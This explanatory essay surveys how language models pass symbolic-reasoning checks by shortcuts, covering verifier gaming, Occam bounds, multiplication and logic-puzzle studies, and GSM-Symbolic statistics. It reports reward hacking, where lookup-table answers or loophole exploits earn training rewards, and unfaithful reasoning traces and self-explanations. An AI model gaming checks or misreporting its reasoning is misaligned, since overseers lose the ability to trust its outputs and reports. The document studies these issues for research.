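# Shortcuts and needless length in language models' symbolic reasoning

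## What counts as a shortcut, and why length can matter

Symbolic reasoning tasks ask a language model for something with an exact meaning, such as a logical rule, a formula, a computer program, a mathematical proof, or a worked numerical answer. Because the meaning is exact, a program can check the output without a human reader, which makes these tasks convenient for testing and training models. However, a model can pass with an output that lacks the reasoning the task's designer wanted, or with an answer or working many times longer than the task needs. The extra length is sometimes a sign that the model missed an idea, but not always.

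### Six plants

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, explain the problem with alien plants, some of them toxic. Suppose, stretching their example a little, that a model receives these six:

| Plant | Leaves | Height | Stem | Soil | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plant_01 | purple | tall | thorny | dry | toxic |
| plant_02 | green | tall | smooth | wet | safe |
| plant_03 | purple | short | smooth | wet | toxic |
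| plant_04 | green | short | thorny | wet | safe |
| plant_05 | purple | tall | thorny | wet | toxic |
| plant_06 | green | short | smooth | dry | safe |

The model has to write a rule that picks out the toxic plants. Whoever set the task had leaf colour in mind. Here are three possible answers:

- purple(x)
- x = plant_01 or x = plant_03 or x = plant_05
- (tall(x) and thorny(x)) or (short(x) and smooth(x) and wet(x))

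Each formula labels all six plants correctly, but the one about height, stems and soil works only because of which plants happened to be in the table.

A checker is a program that tests whether an output is correct (many papers say "verifier"). An extensional check tests only whether the output gives the right labels on the examples shown. The name comes from logic, where the extension of a description is the set of things it picks out. On these plants all three answers pick out the same set, so all three pass. Comparing an answer word for word with the designer's own rule would be too strict, because equivalent rules can differ in the order of their parts or the names of their variables. Helff and colleagues give this as the reason evaluations so often use the extensional check.

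The intended rule is the general rule, formula or method that the designer wanted to elicit, in this case the rule about purple leaves. A shortcut is a way to pass the check without finding or using the intended rule. The answer that names the toxic plants one by one is a case listing, which in code is a lookup table.

Testing the answers on new plants can tell them apart. Suppose plant_07 is purple, short and thorny and grows on dry soil, while plant_08 is green, tall and thorny and grows on wet soil. The purple rule labels both correctly, and the fitted formula gets both wrong. The listing treats every plant it doesn't name as safe, so it wrongly labels plant_07 safe and is right about plant_08 only by luck. A test on new examples that the model did not see is called a held-out test. Its scores need careful reading because lucky answers can raise them. If three quarters of the new plants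 are safe, a listing with no general rule still scores 75%. Giving the same plants new names (a renaming test) also exposes the listing, but it would not expose the fitted formula.

The answers also differ in size. Formula size is the number of nodes in a formula's syntax tree, the diagram that shows how its parts nest. Each attribute test, each "and" and each "or" counts as one node, so the purple rule has size 1, the listing 5 and the fitted formula 9. The listing grows by two nodes with every further toxic plant in the examples, while the purple rule stays at size 1. Bloat means size far above that of a known reference solution, and each study sets its own threshold. *INDUCTION* (Batzoglou, 2026), a benchmark of logical formulas, sets it at more than 25 nodes above the reference, so none of the answers for the six plants is bloated yet by that standard.

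### Shortcut learning

Machine learning researchers knew about shortcuts before they had language models writing formulas. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned to use position instead of shape. Nothing in the training pictures showed that shape was the intended rule, and counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller.

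Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by how widely they work. Some rules fit only the training examples, which is ordinary overfitting. Others also work on fresh examples from the same source but fail when the source changes systematically, and only these count as shortcuts in their scheme. By that definition, the plant listing is an overfitted rule. The broader sense of "shortcut" suits language models' outputs better, because many checkers don't test on fresh examples. But the narrower sense shows that a rule can pass a held-out test and still be a shortcut. If every purple plant in a collection grows in the same greenhouse bed, a rule about the bed will pass any held-out test drawn from that collection.

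They also concede that the choice of intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". This is less of a problem for symbolic tasks than for photographs, since the designer has usually written down the intended rule, but it still arises. When the task asks for a worked answer, the designer intends a method. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) counts numerical search or enumeration as a shortcut where the problem called for a derivation, even if the number is right, though someone who only needs the number may not mind.

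### Checkers as teachers

All this matters more because checkers are used to train models as well as grade them. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a checker's result is the training reward. The model writes answers to a problem, a fixed function marks them, and training makes the kinds of answer that pass more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model's starting behaviour. Earlier methods marked answers with a second neural network trained on human preferences. Helff and colleagues describe RLVR as the dominant way to scale up models' reasoning.

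RLVR is appealing because a program that runs unit tests or verifies a proof can't be swayed by a persuasive answer the way a learned judge can. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a long technical survey, recognises only one remaining way for RLVR to fail, which is when incorrect solutions pass. This is a large exception, and *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes one case of it, in which checkers run only the tests visible to the model and can reward code that lacks the intended function. In the plant example, an extensional check gives the same reward to the purple rule, the listing and the fitted formula. If the listing is the easiest to produce, nothing in that reward steers the model toward the other two.

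### What a pass leaves open

People tend to conflate three claims about an answer that has passed a check: that the output passes the check, that it states the intended rule, and that the written reasoning is how the model reached it. The checker establishes the first claim, unless the checker has bugs. Someone can investigate the second, which is also about the output, by trying new examples, renaming objects or reading the formula.

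The claim about how the model got there concerns the reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its final answer. Researchers call a trace faithful to the extent that its steps match the process that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains that this process is hard to read from a model's internals, so researchers look for inconsistencies in behaviour. For example, a model may change its answer because of a hint in the question and then argue for the new answer on other grounds. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) proposes a more direct test, altering the trace to see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model may have answered straight from the question and written the reasoning as a rationalisation.

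The evidence on whether traces are faithful is mixed. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites several experiments in which models used a hint and left it out of the trace, and others suggesting that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the written steps to get the answer. Either way, the quality of the trace doesn't determine the quality of the rule. A model could ramble about soil and still write the good rule purple(x), or produce a sensible-looking trace about leaf colour and end with a listing.

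### Why size bears on trust

Six plants can be labelled "toxic" or "safe" in 2^6 = 64 ways, and for each of these there is a case listing that fits. Because a listing would fit even if the labels had been assigned by coin toss, its fit is no evidence that a rule exists, let alone that the model found one. The table's eight single-attribute rules (purple, green, tall, short, thorny, smooth, wet, dry) match only eight of the 64 labellings between them, so coin-toss labels would fit none of these rules seven times out of eight. When purple(x) fits, that is therefore some evidence of a rule.

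In statistical learning theory, a set of rules "shatters" a group of examples if it contains a rule for every possible labelling of them. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, stresses that simplicity in this theory is a property of the set of candidate rules, not of any single rule in it. Kanade (2017), in the lecture notes *Consistent Learners, Occam's Razor*, writes a listing of the examples as a program with one "if" for each example, and objects that this explanation is as long as the data.

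Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth stated and proved this formally in *Occam's razor* (1987). They showed that a fast method for finding a nearly smallest rule consistent with the observations yields a fast method for learning, meaning predicting new cases well. *Occam's Razor*, the second chapter of Kearns and Vazirani's 1994 textbook on computational learning theory, gives the short counting argument behind this result in full.

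Fix a set H of candidate rules before looking at any examples, and write |H| for the number of rules in it. Call a rule bad if its error is at least e, meaning that it mislabels a randomly drawn object with probability e or more. A bad rule gets one random example right with probability at most 1 − e. If the examples are independent, it gets all m of them right with probability at most (1 − e)^m. There are at most |H| bad rules, and the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. So:

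chance that some bad rule in H fits all m examples ≤ |H| × (1 − e)^m

A rule with an error of 0.2 has a probability of 0.8^50, or about 0.000014, of fitting 50 independent examples. With 2^10 candidate rules, roughly a thousand, the bound is about 0.015. A model that searches the whole set and returns any rule that fits will therefore return one that is wrong at least a fifth of the time in at most 1.5% of such samples. The search doesn't weaken this bound, because the sum already covers every rule the model might have tried. With 2^40 candidates, about a trillion, the formula gives roughly 16 million, which is useless as a bound because no probability exceeds 1. At this error level, each doubling of H requires about three more examples, so the larger set would need about 144 examples to get the same bound as the smaller set with 50.

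Length matters because there are few short descriptions. Only 2^10 strings of ten binary digits exist, against 2^40 strings of forty, so a rule that needs forty digits comes from a much larger set. Listings are the worst case. Even a set with just one listing for each labelling of m objects has 2^m members, which turns the bound into (2 × (1 − e))^m. For any error e up to one half, this is at least 1 however many examples there are. But Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues state in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989) that learning is feasible if one can efficiently find a rule that explains the sample and is sufficiently more compact than the sample.

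### Where the bound gives out

For the six plants and eight single-attribute rules, the bound is 8 times 0.8^6, or about 2.1, so a table this small gives no guarantee even for the purple rule. It would take 23 plants to bring the bound under 0.05.

The independence assumption is the one most likely to fail in practice, because benchmark designers often choose examples on purpose. Batzoglou's generator, for example, keeps a new example world only if that world eliminates at least one rival formula that had survived so far. This presumably makes lucky fits rarer, but the examples are no longer independent draws, so the formula above doesn't apply as it stands. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, remark that the effect of dropping the assumption is often hard to assess. The bound also covers only new objects from the same source. The corner rule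 for stars and moons is short and would satisfy it easily, so the bound protects against overfitting but not against shortcuts in the narrower sense that Geirhos and colleagues use.

A rule's size also depends on the language it is written in. A botanist with a single word for "tall and thorny, or else short, smooth and on wet soil" could write the fitted formula as one node. Keinath-Esmail and Louis accept this dependence and argue that it reflects something real, since the choice of representation affects what a learner can learn.

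A long formula can also be right. "Purple(x) and (tall(x) or short(x))" is five times the size of the intended rule but agrees with it on every plant, whether or not the plant is in the table. The statistician Cosma Shalizi goes further in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), arguing that the proof depends on having few candidate rules, and that short rules satisfy it only because there are few of them. He numbers all possible rules and admits only those whose numbers have an unusual, extremely large form. Most of these rules are enormous programs, but so few qualify that the same guarantee holds.

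The philosopher Daniel Herrmann went further in 2020 and described an "Anti-Occam" method that keeps only the most complex rules and, he claimed, learns just as well. Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that the method isn't well defined, because there may be endlessly many longer ways to write a rule, so there may be no most complex one. But they agree with Herrmann that the theorem gives no reason to think simple rules are truer. They see it as practically useful, because a learner who starts with short rules and moves on to longer ones will eventually reach the right one without knowing anything about it beforehand.

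Length seems to matter because a bloated formula that passes its tests lacks an assurance that a compact one could have had, so it needs another kind of evidence. Batzoglou tested formulas on held-out worlds and found that compact ones carried over far better than bloated ones.

### Long outputs and long traces

This counting does not apply directly to a long reasoning trace. If a model writes ten thousand words and finishes with purple(x), the rule to be judged is only one node long. A long trace raises separate questions, such as what the extra text was for and whether the answer depended on it.

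A shortcut can even involve less reasoning. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), Xinpeng Wang and colleagues assume that models exploit a loophole when that is easier than solving the problem. Their method measures how early in a trace the reasoning is enough to earn the reward, and treats unusually early success as a sign of cheating. It detected more of the cheating than a language model that read the traces for suspicious content.

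But models also often reach their answer early when no one has planted a loophole. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that, across five reasoning models, 41–52% of the tokens (the word fragments in which models write) came after the model had first reached its final answer. *Concise-9B* (2026) found that the answer was fixed before the end in more than four fifths of traces. Much of this looks like overthinking, which is reasoning that continues well after the model could already answer correctly, although both measurements also count traces that settled early on a wrong answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, could read a model's final answer from its internal activity long before the text revealed it, especially on easy recall questions, whereas hard multi-step questions showed what they regard as genuine reasoning.

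The length of a trace is also a poor gauge of how hard the problem was. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026), five reasoning models produced longer traces on puzzles that took people longer, but the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) found that length somewhat matched difficulty on problems close to the training data, but not on problems with a different structure, including ones that should have needed almost no computation.

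## Multi-digit multiplication and small logic puzzles

In 2022 and 2023, researchers used multiplication and some simple logic puzzles to test whether language models learn a general procedure or piece together familiar fragments. Multiplication suited this test because anyone can count the steps a problem needs, most people learn the intended rule at school, a checker only has to compare two numbers, and there are about 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, which is a lot to memorise. The models tested are long out of date and their scores are now mostly of historical interest, but the question of what they had learned is still only partly answered.

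### A product as a graph of steps

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, studied three tasks: multiplying whole numbers, filling in a grid from clues about houses and their owners, and picking numbers from a list to get the largest sum without picking two neighbours. For each task they wrote out a standard method as a computation graph. Every intermediate value is a node, and arrows lead into it from the values used to calculate it. For 47 × 56, long multiplication gives these steps:

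| Step | Calculation | Needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 7 = 42, write 2, carry 4 | the inputs |
| 2 | 6 × 4 + 4 = 28, giving 282 | the inputs and the carry from step 1 |
| 3 | 5 × 7 = 35, write 5, carry 3 | the inputs |
| 4 | 5 × 4 + 3 = 23, giving 235 | the inputs and the carry from step 3 |
| 5 | 282 + 2350 = 2632 | steps 2 and 4 |

The depth of the graph is the length of its longest chain of dependent steps. Dividing the number of nodes by the depth gives the average parallelism, roughly how many values someone has to keep track of at once. Both grow as the numbers being multiplied get longer. Multiplying two two-digit numbers takes four one-digit products, and multiplying two five-digit numbers takes 25.

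GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit products right and ChatGPT got 55%, and accuracy fell towards zero as the numbers grew. Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication questions with answers. It became nearly perfect on new questions of the sizes it had trained on but did very badly on larger ones. Training on written-out working, which they call a scratchpad, gave the same result. They also kept training long after the scores had levelled off, because networks sometimes memorise examples first and learn a general rule much later (an effect called grokking). One such run cost $50,000 and brought no improvement on larger numbers.

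Someone who knows long multiplication can multiply larger numbers with the same few operations. GPT-3's failure on larger numbers is therefore good evidence that it hadn't learned the general method, though it might have learned a procedure that works only for a fixed number of digits.

### Familiar pieces

The wrong answers were often partly right, in a predictable way. The last digit of 47 × 56 is the last digit of 7 × 6 = 42, whatever the tens digits are. The first digit is also easy here, because the product must lie between 40 × 50 = 2000 and 50 × 60 = 3000. The middle digits take more work. Dziri and colleagues measured this with relative information gain, the share of the uncertainty about an output digit Y that goes away once one knows some input digits X:

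(H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the entropy of Y, a measure of how unpredictable it is, and H(Y | X) is the entropy left after seeing X. For two-digit numbers, the last digits of the two factors have a gain of 1 for the last digit of the product, and their first digits have a gain of 0.79 for its first digit. For the middle digits, the best pair of input digits has a gain of only about 0.1. The models got the first and last digits right far more often than the whole answer.

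The main evidence that models match familiar pieces of calculation comes from their training data. Dziri and colleagues took each value in a model's working, together with everything that led to it, and counted how often that exact calculation appeared in training. Calculations from correctly answered problems appeared much more often than those from wrongly answered ones. They conclude that models largely reduce multi-step reasoning to matching fragments from their training data.

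This is a correlation, and some of it may come from the way they counted. Their definition uses the model's own working, and a step such as 6 × 7 = 45 can't match anything in a training set of correct arithmetic. Problems where the model made a mistake would therefore score lower even if it followed a general rule and made occasional mistakes. Some pieces, such as those involving zeros, are probably also both common and easy.

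Dziri and colleagues also looked for right answers with wrong working. On four-digit by two-digit products, a size outside the training range, 82.3% of the correct final answers had at least one error in the computation graph. A checker that compares only final answers would mark all of these correct. They take this as a sign that the model had memorised common products. The model may instead have reached the answers internally, with little use of the scratchpad. The percentage covers only correct answers, which may have been few at this size.

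Dziri and colleagues measured the depth and width of the correct calculation and the accuracy of the result. They did not measure whether models write more than they need to, though people sometimes cite their work as evidence of this. They chose the length of the scratchpads themselves, after trying several versions, from verbose to concise, and keeping the one that worked best. A training example with a scratchpad was about 250 tokens long, compared with 20 for a question and answer alone.

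### Compounding errors

*Faith and Fate* also gives a theoretical argument that these models should fail on large problems. Suppose that each step is correct with probability 0.99, that errors are independent, and that any error makes the answer wrong. Then the probability that a hundred steps are all correct is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers already takes a hundred one-digit products, before any addition.

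The formal version allows for lucky recoveries. Let p be the chance of a slip at each step, r the chance that a step turns wrong working back into right working, and s_n the chance that the working is right after n steps. If r is an upper limit on recovery, then:

s_n ≤ (1 − p) × s_(n−1) + r × (1 − s_(n−1))

Over many steps this bound approaches r / (r + p), where the losses from slips balance the gains from recoveries. Dziri and colleagues argue that r is usually far smaller than p, because a wrong number rarely leads to the right one by accident. If so, accuracy ends up close to zero.

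A model can recover from errors deliberately by checking its work. With p = 0.01 and r = 0.09, the limit is 0.9 instead of zero. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) gives an example of an error that a check would have caught. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked out 62 × 79 and got both partial products right, 558 and 4340, but added them up to 4858. Casting out nines exposes the mistake. Adding up digits repeatedly reduces 62 to 8 and 79 to 7, and their product, 56, reduces to 2. The correct answer must also reduce to 2, as 4898 does, but 4858 reduces to 7. Qwen3-8B didn't catch the error, but after reinforcement learning it got this product right.

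The error rate isn't fixed either. A model that makes one error in 10,000 steps will complete a hundred steps correctly 99% of the time. Dziri and colleagues themselves recommended refinement methods, and their mathematics applies to any imperfect calculator, including a person working by hand. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, October 2026) mentions in passing that language models have settled open research problems, including some Erdős conjectures and the Navier–Stokes problem. Those proofs presumably involve long chains of dependent steps. The formula is still right, but it predicts failure only for a model that makes frequent errors and seldom corrects them.

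### SimpleLogic

The multiplication experiments exposed a missing rule by making the problems bigger. An experiment from the year before exposed one without leaving the original set of problems. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, designed a family of puzzles called SimpleLogic. Each puzzle has facts, if-then rules and a query, and the model has to decide whether the query follows. For example:

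- Facts: Alice is kind. Alice is tall.
- Rules: If kind, then brave. If brave and tall, then calm.
- Query: Is Alice calm?

The rules give "brave" and then "calm", so the answer is true and the reasoning depth is two. Puzzles in the family have 5 to 30 adjectives, rules with one to three conditions, and depths from zero to six. The adjectives have no meaning in the puzzles and the sentences follow a fixed template, so general knowledge doesn't help.

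The model was BERT, an early language model, which read the whole puzzle and output true or false without writing out any steps. Zhang and colleagues first showed that BERT can solve the puzzles. They set its weights by hand so that each layer after the first applies the rules once, and this version solved every puzzle up to depth ten.

They then trained BERT in the ordinary way on randomly generated puzzles, using two generators. The rule-first generator draws facts and rules at random and works out what follows from them. The label-first generator decides at random which adjectives are true and then draws facts and rules that fit. Either one can produce any puzzle in the family. These are the test accuracies in percent, where a coin toss would get 50:

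| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 2 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| rule-first | rule-first | 99.7 | 95.5 |
| rule-first | label-first | 99.3 | 57.3 |
| label-first | label-first | 99.9 | 99.0 |
| label-first | rule-first | 53.0 | 69.2 |

Training on a mixture of both brought accuracy on the mixture back to 95.6% at depth six. But when Zhang and colleagues slightly changed the label-first generator so that puzzles had more alternative proofs, accuracy at depth six fell to 55.2%.

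Their explanation is that simple statistics of a puzzle are good predictors of its answer. Adding a rule cannot make a provable statement unprovable, so puzzles with more rules tend to have the answer "true". Among the rule-first puzzles with 80 rules, 92.7% are true. Puzzles with more conditions per rule tend to have the answer "false", because each rule is harder to trigger. The strength of these correlations depends on the generator, so a model that relies on them does well on puzzles from one generator and badly on puzzles from another. Relying on them is a shortcut in the narrow sense that Geirhos and colleagues use, since the model passes a held-out test from the same generator.

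To test the explanation, they rebuilt the rule-first training set so that the number of rules no longer predicted the answer for puzzles with up to 80 rules. On puzzles balanced this way, the original model's accuracy at depth six fell from 95.5% to 88.3%, which shows that it had been using the rule count. A model trained on the balanced puzzles scored 68.1% on label-first puzzles of that depth, up from the original model's 57.3%.

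That still leaves most of the gap, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to other statistical features that they think are too numerous to remove. Balancing one combination of three features would take at least 56 times as many generated puzzles. I think the evidence is strong for the rule count but weaker for the other features, because a model with a roughly correct procedure that fails on deep puzzles might also behave this way.

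 BERT also had to answer in a single pass, so the experiment says little about models that write out their steps.

### What networks learn about multiplication

Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, trained two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, to multiply three- to five-digit numbers and scored each digit of the answer separately. Accuracy was above 95% for the first and last digits but fell to about 10% for the middle digits, no better than random guessing.

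Deng and colleagues explain this U shape by how few input digits a model needs to guess each output digit well. For each output digit, they set some of the input digits to zero, multiplied what was left, and counted how often that gave the right digit. Two input digits are enough to get the last digit every time, but no small selection works well for the middle digits. They conclude that models learn a series of increasingly complex digit patterns instead of the multiplication algorithm. The U shape alone doesn't prove this, since the middle digits are the hardest under any method. But if the models were doing long multiplication from right to left with occasional slips, their accuracy should fall towards the left, and they did very well on the leftmost digit.

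Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, asked what the middle digits require. (The transformer is the network design behind nearly all language models.) They add up the one-digit products column by column:

- units: 7 × 6 = 42, write 2, carry 4
- tens: 4 × 6 + 7 × 5 + 4 = 63, write 3, carry 6
- hundreds: 4 × 5 + 6 = 26, write 6, carry 2

Putting the last carry in front gives 47 × 56 = 2632. The running totals 42, 63 and 26 contain everything a network needs to write the next digit and continue.

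Bai and colleagues trained a small transformer on four-digit by four-digit products. With ordinary training on questions and answers, it got about 81% of individual digits right but under 1% of whole products. It learned the digits at both ends but never learned four of the middle ones, and a larger network stalled at the same point. An identical small network reached 100% on unseen products when the researchers included the working in its training examples at first, then gradually removed it. The training set had 80,800 examples, about a thousandth of all possible products, so the network can't have been looking up whole answers. Inside it, the researchers found parts that multiplied pairs of digits, stored the results and retrieved them later.

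They also trained the network to predict the running totals as a side task, and it reached 99% accuracy without seeing any worked examples. So this kind of network can represent a working method but doesn't learn one through ordinary training. But the test products were all the same size as those in training, so the result doesn't show that the method works on longer numbers.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes part of this diagnosis. It attributes the difficulty to writing numbers in a line, which places digits that belong together far apart. When the digit products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough.

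Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a method that a model has learned but rarely uses. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), small models were trained on multiplication examples, some fully worked and some giving only the answer. When only 10% or 25% of the examples included working, the models' most likely answers were almost always wrong. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy from about zero to 100%, probably because the models occasionally produced the full working, got the answer right, and were rewarded for it.

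Models trained on general text seem to multiply differently depending on their size. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The small ones did better on products that appear in a text corpus, which suggests they relied on memory. The larger ones had more trouble with carrying, and more of their wrong answers were off by a multiple of ten up to 100, similar to the mistakes people make in long multiplication.

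Bolton and colleagues found a different pattern in Qwen3.5-2B. When the model got the tens digit wrong, its digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% expected by chance. A carrying error of one would change the parity, so these mistakes don't look like ordinary slips in long multiplication. The Llama and Gemma models they tested showed no such pattern, so language models may not all multiply in the same way.

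### Addition inside Claude

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced addition, which is simpler than multiplication, inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic. As the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the sum and another worked out its last digit. The second pathway included a component that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and favours answers ending in 5. Together the two pathways produced 95.

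The last-digit component works like a lookup table, which can still be reliable because there are only 100 pairs of final digits. Children memorise the same table. Combining the last digit with an estimate is also sound. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate less than five away from the true sum is enough to identify the right one.

When asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing it. The mismatch shows that a model's account of its own method can be wrong. It is weaker evidence about reasoning traces, because Claude did the sum without written steps and explained it afterwards, while a trace comes before the answer and can contribute to it.

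Other models may add in a related way. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. They propose that the models add by rotating this helix, much as turning a clock hand forward four hours moves it from five to nine. A position on a helix can record both a number's rough size and its place in a repeating cycle, which would fit the two pathways in Claude.

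Some addition methods do fail on part of the problem. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) found that models writing a sum from left to right look only one digit ahead to predict a carry. That isn't enough for 147 + 255, because the tens digits add up to 9, so whether the answer starts with 3 or 4 depends on the units. Only ten of the 100 possible digit pairs add up to 9, so the shortcut usually works for two numbers, but it fails for several numbers, where the carries are more complicated.

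### With and without a calculator

Models have become much better at multiplying without writing out steps. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models now solve over 90% of three-digit multiplication problems this way, compared with 59% for GPT-4 in 2023. Frontier models still can't do five-digit multiplication unless they can write out steps.

Written reasoning helps a lot on harder calculations. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested eight leading models on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. Models that answered without reasoning did very poorly on multiplication, and none scored above 60% on a measure of roughly what share of the significant digits is right before the first error. Results improved only when models could write a large number of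 reasoning tokens, between 5,000 and 30,000 for a single difficult calculation.

A calculator or a short program avoids most of this, provided the model uses it when needed and enters the right numbers. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested several models from 2024 and 2025 on adding two numbers of up to 100 digits. As the numbers got longer, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Bolton and colleagues note that commercial models often use tools for large calculations.

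This makes it harder to infer a model's ability from a correct product. Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use calculators, and the visible reasoning was consistent with that, but they could not check what the companies' systems did out of view. They therefore treat those models' scores as an upper bound on what the models can do unaided.

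## School word problems with changed names and numbers

Tests of mathematical reasoning in words have mostly used fixed, published collections of problems, so a model may have seen the questions and answers in training. In October 2024 a team mostly from Apple checked for this by changing the names and numbers in school maths problems. Scores fell, and the team concluded that language models imitate reasoning they have seen. Later re-tests revealed problems with both the statistics and the wording. Tests using altered versions of famous puzzles have since given better evidence for a similar conclusion.

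### From question to template

GSM8K is a collection of more than 8,000 school maths problems that need only the four basic operations. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) turned 100 of its test questions into templates. In one, Sophie gets out building blocks, stuffed animals and stacking rings for her nephew, then buys a tube of bouncy balls. The question gives the new total and asks how many balls were in the tube.

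The template replaces the name, the relative and the numbers with variables. Each variable has a range of allowed values, and the counts of the four kinds of toy must add up to the total. Here is the original with two instances. Valeria's comes from the benchmark, while Omar's is invented but stays within the template's ranges.

| Version | Blocks | Animals | Rings | Total | Balls (answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
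| Sophie and her nephew (original) | 31 | 8 | 9 | 62 | 14 |
| Valeria and her nephew | 71 | 47 | 30 | 238 | 90 |
| Omar and his cousin | 12 | 25 | 40 | 180 | 103 |

Adding the first three numbers and subtracting their sum from the total solves all three. A model that had memorised the answer 14 would get the new versions wrong.

Another variant adds an irrelevant clause. Suppose Omar's question also says that six of the stuffed animals are smaller than the rest. The answer is still 103, but a model that leaves out the six small animals will get 109.

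Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 instances of each template, which gave them 5,000 questions in 50 sets of 100. They also made harder versions by adding one or two clauses that do affect the answer, such as a discount on large bills. These are some of their results, in percent correct:

| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
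| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

New names alone did little harm. Gemma2-9B-it scored 88.6% with new names, 83.1% with new numbers and 79.1% with both.

The irrelevant clauses lowered accuracy far more. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. He has 190 kiwis, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five and answered 185. Another question was how much Liam should pay for some school supplies at today's prices, with a note that prices had been 10% lower last year. The model o1-preview took 10% off. Llama3-8B barely improved when it was first shown eight solved versions of the same question without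 the irrelevant clause.

Mirzadeh and colleagues inferred that models turn statements into operations without understanding them, and hypothesised that the models replicate reasoning steps from their training data. But in their own results, new names and numbers made almost no difference to the performance of GPT-4o or Llama3-8B-instruct. Support for a claim about language models in general therefore had to come mainly from the results on problems with irrelevant clauses.

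### Why 5,000 questions are not 5,000 trials

If a model knows how to solve the toy problem, it will probably solve most of the 50 versions, and if it misunderstands the problem it will probably fail most of them. The fiftieth version therefore adds much less information than a new problem would. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for this:

effective number of questions = N / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

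N is the number of questions, m is the number of versions per template, and r is the correlation between answers to two versions of the same template. With 5,000 questions and 50 versions per template, a correlation of 0.5 leaves the equivalent of about 196 independent questions. If a model gets either all or none of each template's versions right, only 100 are left. Gemma-2-27B-it, one of the models in a later re-test, did this on 56 of the 100 templates.

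The score on the original problems is also uncertain, because there are only 100 of them. For a model with a true accuracy of 87%, the standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) is √(0.87 × 0.13 / 100), or about 3.4 percentage points. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested for significance, but they compared the 50 set scores with the original score as if that score were exact. Gemma2-9B-it's drop of 7.9 points is nearly 19 standard errors by this method, but a little over two when measured against the uncertainty in the original score.

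*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2024), an early critique, took this uncertainty into account. Only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new names and numbers, and one did significantly better. A difference is significant here if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time.

### Which drops survive

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the open models again. Their statistical model gives each template its own difficulty:

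log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × V + u

V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version, u is how easy or hard the template is for that model, and b is the effect of changing the question. To estimate the uncertainty in b, they resampled whole templates with replacement 2,000 times and refitted the equation each time. This keeps the versions of a template together, so 50 similar answers aren't counted as 50 independent ones.

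The drop was significant for eight of the 20 models:

| Model | Original (%) | New versions (%) | Still significant after allowing for larger numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0 | 39.7 | yes |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0 | 27.5 | no |
| Gemma-7B-it | 31.0 | 22.8 | no |
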